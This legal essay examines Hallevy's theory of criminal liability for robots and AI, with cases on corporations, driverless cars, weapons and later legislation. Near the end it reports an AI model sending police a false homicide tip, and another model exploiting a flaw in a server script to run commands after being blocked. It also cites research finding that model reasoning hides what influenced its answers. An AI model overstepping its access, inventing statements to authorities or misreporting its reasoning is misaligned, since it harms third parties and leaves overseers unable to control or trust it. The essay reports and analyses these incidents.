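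Retraining or disabling a dangerous machine is sensible, but neither requires a conviction. Manufacturers can recall and reprogram a faulty product, and Lemley and Casey note that misbehaving robots have already been taken offline permanently. Hu likens rewriting a robot's moral algorithms to a hospital order, by which a court sends a mentally ill offender for treatment, while Hallevy treats reprogramming as rehabilitation for a guilty robot. The robot guard could therefore be reprogrammed whether a court convicted it, found it insane or never heard the case.

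### The corporation as a precedent

Hallevy uses the corporation as his main precedent for convicting something that cannot feel. Giannini quotes his 2010 view that there is "no substantive legal difference" between the criminal liability of corporations and that of AI entities. Beato reports a similar argument from the book, that courts convict and punish corporations separately from any guilty employees even though corporations have no feelings or moral sentiments.

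The precedent does show that a being without feelings can be guilty in law. Doubts about punishing such a being are much older than robots. Fortune quotes Edward Thurlow, an English lord chancellor, who asked how anyone could expect a corporation to have a conscience when it had "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". *Revenge against Robots* (Mulligan, 2018) quotes the media scholar Peter Asaro, who observes that a robot does have a body. But Asaro is not sure that kicking it would achieve retribution, reform or deterrence.

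Hallevy told Beato by email that liability is part of a "deal" in which corporations also get "certain basic rights", such as the right to sue people, other corporations and even their own shareholders. He would think of AI entities in much the same way. Such rights would solve one of his problems, since a robot that could own money could pay a fine. But a robot, unlike a corporation, has no directors to decide when it sues. If its owner decided, a claim against the owner would be unlikely to get to court.

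The larger difference is that corporations act through people. Under American federal law, as Gless and colleagues explain, a corporation is criminally liable for what its agents do on its behalf, for its benefit and within their authority. For some offences, the Model Penal Code requires conduct by a senior manager. Punishment works through people as well. Gless and colleagues argue that a corporate fine is meant to affect those with an interest in the company's finances, such as shareholders and managers, who can then change how it behaves. A robot has no shareholders or managers who could respond this way. Its owner could, but a court can fine an owner who is at fault without convicting the robot.

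Hu, who complained that Hallevy took the extension of criminal liability from corporations to robots for granted, offers an argument for it. In Giannini's summary, she borrows the philosopher Peter French's view that a corporation acts intentionally when it acts for corporate reasons, which come from policies set by its internal decision structure. She argues that a robot's moral algorithms play the same role, since they represent the views of the people who trained it. She adds that American courts sometimes convict a corporation when none of its people is guilty. This is a good reply to those who think a conviction always requires a guilty human. It helps less with punishment, because a corporation, unlike a robot, has a workforce that can respond to a fine even if everyone in it is innocent.

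### Punishment without understanding

Gless and colleagues make the more basic objection that a robot cannot connect what is "done to" it with what it did wrong. Because a robot has no will to live, destroying it would not affect it as execution affects a person, though it might look like an execution to an observer. They compare an agent without a conscience to a young child or a severely ill person, whom the state may restrain but has little reason to blame.

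In Germany the principle of blameworthiness is a matter of constitutional law. The Federal Court of Justice held in 1952 that people deserve blame because they can choose right over wrong, and the Constitutional Court has since said that not even a constitutional amendment could abolish the principle. As of 2016, Germany also had no true corporate criminal liability. Hallevy presents his treatise as based on the law of most modern legal systems, but Germany is a large exception.

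Gless and colleagues do not rule out punishing robots in the future. A robot might one day evaluate its own decisions through a system of merits and demerits, which lawyers could treat as analogous to moral choice. Engineers would then have to teach it to associate certain changes in its surroundings with the wrongfulness of its earlier acts. Omohundro's chess-playing robot meets only part of this standard. It can predict that killing leads to shutdown, but it would treat shutdown as the same kind of problem as a flat battery.

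Hu avoids the difficulty by adopting the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's definition of punishment, which requires pain "or other consequences normally considered unpleasant". She argues that it is enough if ordinary members of the community consider the consequences unpleasant, so destroying a robot would qualify even if the robot were indifferent to it. However, the punishment would then be addressed to the public rather than to the robot.

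Mulligan argues that the purpose of punishing a robot is to give its victims psychological satisfaction, so what the robot deserves hardly matters. Her example is a gardening robot that learns from experience and, unlike others of its model, starts breaking windows when it should be pruning bushes. If nobody could have foreseen this or can explain it, she thinks blaming the robot is more accurate than blaming its makers. According to Giannini, Mulligan would revive noxal surrender, an old practice that here would mean handing the robot over to the victim or the victim's family.

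The psychological evidence is less encouraging than Mulligan's conclusion. One study she cites found that revenge satisfies people when the wrongdoer suffers and understands why, and she accepts that a robot may be unable to understand. Another found that punishing someone can prolong the punisher's anger by keeping the offender in mind. As a remedy, Mulligan proposes that an authority or the public formally recognise the wrong. But she also says that a court's judgment can satisfy a victim. If so, an inquest or a civil court could probably provide much of the benefit without punishing a machine. That would also spare innocent owners, whose losses Mulligan compares to those of people whose property the state takes because somebody else used it in a crime.

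Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch reach a similar position in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They consider harms for which no guilty person can be found, and build a coherent theory of AI punishment from corporate liability, strict liability and the rules for imputing one party's mental state to another. They think such punishment could deter and could express condemnation, but they reject it because it could have significant drawbacks and would need radical changes to the law. Hallevy denies that such changes are needed. Abbott and Sarch prefer modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, perhaps with wider civil liability.

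Swiss law, as Gless and colleagues describe it, offers a model for one such change. When someone commits an offence in the course of a company's business and poor governance makes it impossible to identify the individual, a court can fine the company up to five million francs. A legislature could extend that rule to offences that a company's robots appear to commit, so that the fine falls on an offender with money to pay it.

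## How the claims fit machine learning and later law

Hallevy published *When Robots Kill* in 2013, when engineers were starting to replace many hand-written rules with machine learning. An engineer might have written an instruction for an older factory robot to stop its arm if a sensor detected an obstacle, and an expert could read that instruction to a court. In machine learning, engineers choose a structure, a large set of examples and a way of scoring the output. An automatic procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the scores. Nobody writes an instruction about obstacles, so if the finished system stops for people, the reason lies somewhere in the weights, and the engineers often can't say where.

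Machine learning strengthens Hallevy's case in one respect. A critic of robot trials could say that an older robot only did what its programmer told it to do, but trained systems regularly do things that no programmer chose, including things their makers tried to prevent. Direct liability, the model in which the machine itself is the offender, suits such acts better than Hallevy's other two models.

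But the machine may not have chosen the act either. Hallevy's typical candidate for direct liability acts on its own accumulated experience, whereas many trained systems stop learning, with their weights fixed, before anyone uses them. The company picked the training examples and the scoring, so a defence lawyer could call a harmful habit a manufacturing defect. Hallevy might reply that courts convict people even though they didn't choose their upbringing. That is fair up to a point, but parents have less control over what a child learns from than the company has over its training examples, and the company sells the trained system.

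Learned systems also make awareness and intent harder to establish. Hallevy's robot guard compares a face with those in its memory, and the comparison could leave a record. A language model can produce the text "I saw him" whether or not anything in the system corresponds to having seen anyone. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can omit what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. A court should therefore not treat such reasoning as a confession, or treat the lack of incriminating statements in it as proof of innocence.

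### Driverless cars

Hallevy's 2010 article uses the example of an autopilot that kills its pilot, but other writers applied his theory to cars. Kingston applied it to speeding. The remark in Reason that self-driving cars must obey the same rules as everyone else is Beato's own. In *Killer cars*, Feldman (2019) argues that if someone hacks a car, the state should prosecute the hacker, and that the software designer might also be an offender under the natural-probable-consequence model for failing to use state-of-the-art security. That is a stricter standard than ordinary negligence, which requires only reasonable care.

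In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, and a prosecution followed. The car was driving itself. Rafaela Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary, had been looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision but never classified her as a pedestrian. The software's designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

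Hallevy's test for negligence is hard to apply here. The car was unaware that a pedestrian was in front of it, and an attentive driver might well have seen her. But whether the car was generally capable of noticing such a fact depends on how a court describes the capability. The car could recognise pedestrians, but its design made no provision for pedestrians where Herzberg was. The car was negligent under the first description, but under the second it was innocent because of its designers' omission. It would be strange to acquit the car for that reason, and this omission would be a good reason for investigating the designers.

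The prosecutors considered only people and the company as possible defendants. In 2019 a county attorney found no basis for charging Uber. Another county's prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. On Hallevy's view, convicting the car as well would not have reduced her guilt. It also would not have made prosecution of the designers more likely.

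Hallevy's argument seems more promising for minor offences, because many require little or no proof of a mental element. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but couldn't ticket it. The department said its citation books had no box for "robot". California legislators had already passed a law that, since July 2026, has allowed officers to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer.

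On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. The restriction closely resembles Hallevy's version of prison for a robot, which is a ban on its useful daily tasks. But California imposed it on a company's whole fleet, without a trial and without considering whether any car was aware of anything.

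Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with the question more systematically. Each approved self-driving vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally the manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. The person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. Regulators can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation. Criminal liability arises mainly when the company gives regulators false safety information or withholds it, and senior managers can be guilty too. As of 2025, the government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

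Under the British scheme, speeding by a self-driving car would be evidence that a company had breached its safety obligations, not an offence by the driving program. This seems a better use of the evidence, since the company can correct every car that runs the same software.

### Weapons

Hallevy's book is about homicide by robots, and military robots are the ones most likely to kill on purpose. Two years later, the security writer Bruce Schneier raised the practical difficulty of assigning responsibility. In *When Thinking Machines Break the Law*, he asks who is responsible if an autonomous drone accidentally kills a crowd of civilians. It could be the officer who entered the mission, the programmers whose software misidentified the people, or those who wrote the part that decided to fire. Some of the programmers might not have known that the military was using their work.

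Human Rights Watch (2015) examined the same gap in accountability for fully autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Among other doctrines, it considered command responsibility, which makes a superior liable for subordinates' crimes that he knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. The doctrine requires a crime by the subordinate, and on the usual view a robot cannot commit one, so a commander would not be liable under it for the robot's actions.

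Under Hallevy's theory, a drone that satisfied the elements of murder would itself have committed a crime, and its commander could be liable for failing to stop it, as with a soldier. This may be the best practical use for machine guilt, although its purpose would be to convict a human being. A court would still have to accept that the drone is a subordinate and that the commander had effective control over it. A legislature could also hold the commander liable by making it a crime to deploy such a weapon recklessly.

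The systems at the centre of the dispute over the Iran war were less autonomous than Schneier's drone. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports as established that the United States and Israel began the war on 28 February 2026, that Palantir's Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

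The causes are still disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

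If a human did make the final decision, Hallevy's direct liability model hardly applies, because the software helped choose a target and a person ordered the attack. The obvious suspects are whoever failed to update the intelligence, whoever ignored a warning and whoever approved the target without checking it. Hallevy's natural probable consequence model covers programmers and users, so it could apply to the person who approved the target. It fitted suppliers poorly even before one company's general-purpose model became a component in another company's targeting system.

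### The bot under arrest

The Swiss artists' shopping bot of 2014, which Beato thought the authorities might arrest, is a simpler case. Besides the ten ecstasy tablets, Schneier lists its purchases as a fake Hungarian passport, fake Diesel jeans, a pair of Nike trainers and a baseball cap with a hidden camera. Prosecutors in St Gallen seized the exhibition's contents, which a postscript to Schneier's essay describes as the bot being "under arrest". A few months later they returned everything except the ecstasy and dropped the matter, because they found that the public interest in the questions the work raised justified exhibiting the drugs. The artists announced that they and the bot had been cleared of all charges.

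The bot bought items at random and, by Hallevy's tests, had no awareness that it was buying drugs. Beato's question about who else could be guilty assumes that a crime took place. A forbidden purchase made without a guilty state of mind satisfies only the external element of an offence, so if the offence also requires knowledge, there may be no offender. The artists were more interesting suspects, because they sent the bot to a market that they knew sold drugs.

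### A false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026, a much more capable agent reportedly sent police a false homicide tip, which provides a better test of Hallevy's claims. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given its model Claude Haiku 4.5 the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". The instructions ruled out logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and sending anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

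At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model submitted a tip about an unsolved killing through PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site. The tip began, "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). It also described seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. It included a request for the police to get in touch, but the name and contact fields were empty.

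In Pennsylvania, it is a misdemeanour to pretend to give the police information about a crime while knowing that one has none, which closely fits these facts. Hallevy would start with the external element, which looks easy to prove because the words purported to come from a witness, there was no witness, and the form belonged to the police. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, which the defence could point out. If that means the police never received the information, the charge would have to be an attempt, which would be harder to establish because it usually requires proof of purpose.

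The mental element requires at least awareness that the form would go to the police and that the sender had no information. On the first fact, the tip used the street name from the page, so the system had processed the page to some extent, and Hallevy could argue that this was enough. The second is harder to establish. A person who typed the tip would know that he was inventing it, but awareness in Hallevy's sense starts with data from senses or sensors, and no sensor detects that the system has never been to a street in Philadelphia. The system would have to represent a gap in its own knowledge, and the fact that it wrote a fluent false sentence is poor evidence that it did.

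Anthropic thinks Claude was probably "only" producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, though it says its view may change. The company has an obvious interest in that explanation. The empty contact fields support it slightly, since a hoaxer who wanted a reply would leave a number, but the instruction against entering personal data could also explain why they are empty.

A court that accepted every premise of Hallevy's theory should probably still acquit. The prosecutor must prove knowledge beyond reasonable doubt, and the evidence fits a system that filled in a form as an exercise about as well as one that registered its own lack of information. Because the offence requires knowledge, the prosecutor could not rely on negligence or strict liability instead.

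The same requirement protects the people at Anthropic. Nobody there appears to have wanted a false tip, so perpetration through another does not apply. Someone could have foreseen that a model that invented tasks on random live pages would eventually send a false statement to somebody who mattered. But Hallevy would convict a merely careless programmer only of an offence that requires no more than negligence, so under his scheme the false tip has no offender.

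Other incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) would give a prosecutor more evidence. Bot Mutiny describes how Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, needed a tool on a university's server for a scientific analysis but could not reach it. The model found a script that returned any file it requested, used it to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code, and exploited the flaw to run commands on the server. Each step used the result of the previous one, so the sequence is hard to explain as example content.

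Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning the model works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. To do that, a system must in some sense have registered the restriction, which is closer to Hallevy's thinking offender than anything at Akashi. But laws against hacking usually require knowledge that the access is unauthorised, and a system could register that one route is blocked without registering that the owner forbids every other route. Hallevy could not dismiss this as ignorance of the law, because whether the university gave permission is a question of fact.

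Criminal law had little to do with what happened in Philadelphia. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 or 8 October, depending on the account. Rosenberg (2026) reports in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* that police officials met the company's representatives. The department called the delay "unacceptable" and said that technology companies must stop their systems from submitting false information. Neither Fortune nor Bot Mutiny mentions charges against anyone.

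Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, built tools that blocked the known cases in tests, and began changing its training. Hallevy would recognise the training as rehabilitation and the disconnection as incapacitation. The company took both steps within days of telling the police, sooner than most courts could hold a first hearing. The weakness of this arrangement is that the company investigated itself. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification. A criminal investigation could force a company to hand over records, but investigators could seek them by investigating the company, without making the model a defendant.

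### Which Claude would stand trial?

Suppose a Philadelphia prosecutor charged "Claude Haiku 4.5" anyway. The name could refer to at least three things:

- The weights, a large file of numbers that training produced and that many computers can hold at once.
- One running copy, with the instructions, webpages and earlier steps in its working memory.
- The deployed product, which combines the weights with standing instructions, filters and tools such as a web browser.

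The running copy best fits Hallevy's elements. If anything was aware of the murder page, it was the process that had the page in its memory at 11:27 that night. But that process had almost certainly ended by the time anyone discovered the tip, so a court would be trying a defendant that no longer existed and that no sentence could affect.

The weights still exist and carry whatever tendency led to the tip, but other copies were using them that evening for unrelated work, such as writing emails or correcting code. Deleting the weights would punish the people using those copies, and would work only if the court found every backup. Retraining produces different weights, so a court would have to decide whether the result was a reformed offender or a new system that had done nothing wrong.

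The product is the easiest of the three to ban, and a regulator would probably choose it. But the product includes choices people made. The same weights with one more instruction, never to submit a form, might not have contacted the police. If the lack of that instruction is part of the offender, then the offender includes an omission by Anthropic's staff.

Hallevy's book avoided much of this by concentrating on tangible robots. A factory robot has a body that witnesses can identify and a court can order someone to switch off. But even a robot's body now identifies the system less reliably, because a fleet of cars can share one set of weights and receive a new set overnight. Corporations raise a similar problem because their staff and directors all eventually change, but a public register identifies each one. A legislature could create a register for AI systems and set rules for when an update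 creates a new system. That would require new law, though, and the main appeal of Hallevy's proposal was that courts could rely on existing law.

### Where the law has gone

No court is known to have convicted an AI system of a crime. Legislators who have considered legal status for machines have mostly rejected it. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, chiefly so that the robots could compensate for damage they caused. The proposal did not become law, and by 2020 the Parliament stated that AI systems have no legal personality. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its duties on the companies and people who provide or use AI.

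Several American states have explicitly ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, along with personhood for animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred government bodies from recognising AI as a person in 2024. These laws bear on Hallevy's argument because offences usually apply to a "person". In 2015 he wrote that lawmakers could avoid robot liability by changing basic definitions, probably meaning those of awareness and intent. The states left those definitions unchanged and used short provisions to address who can be a defendant.

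A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025, House Bill 469, would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and keeping responsibility for the harm they cause with owners, developers and others who use them. It would also prevent AI systems from owning property, so a robot would have no money to pay a fine. Hallevy imagined AI entities getting rights much as corporations do, in exchange for liability, but the Ohio bill would give them neither.
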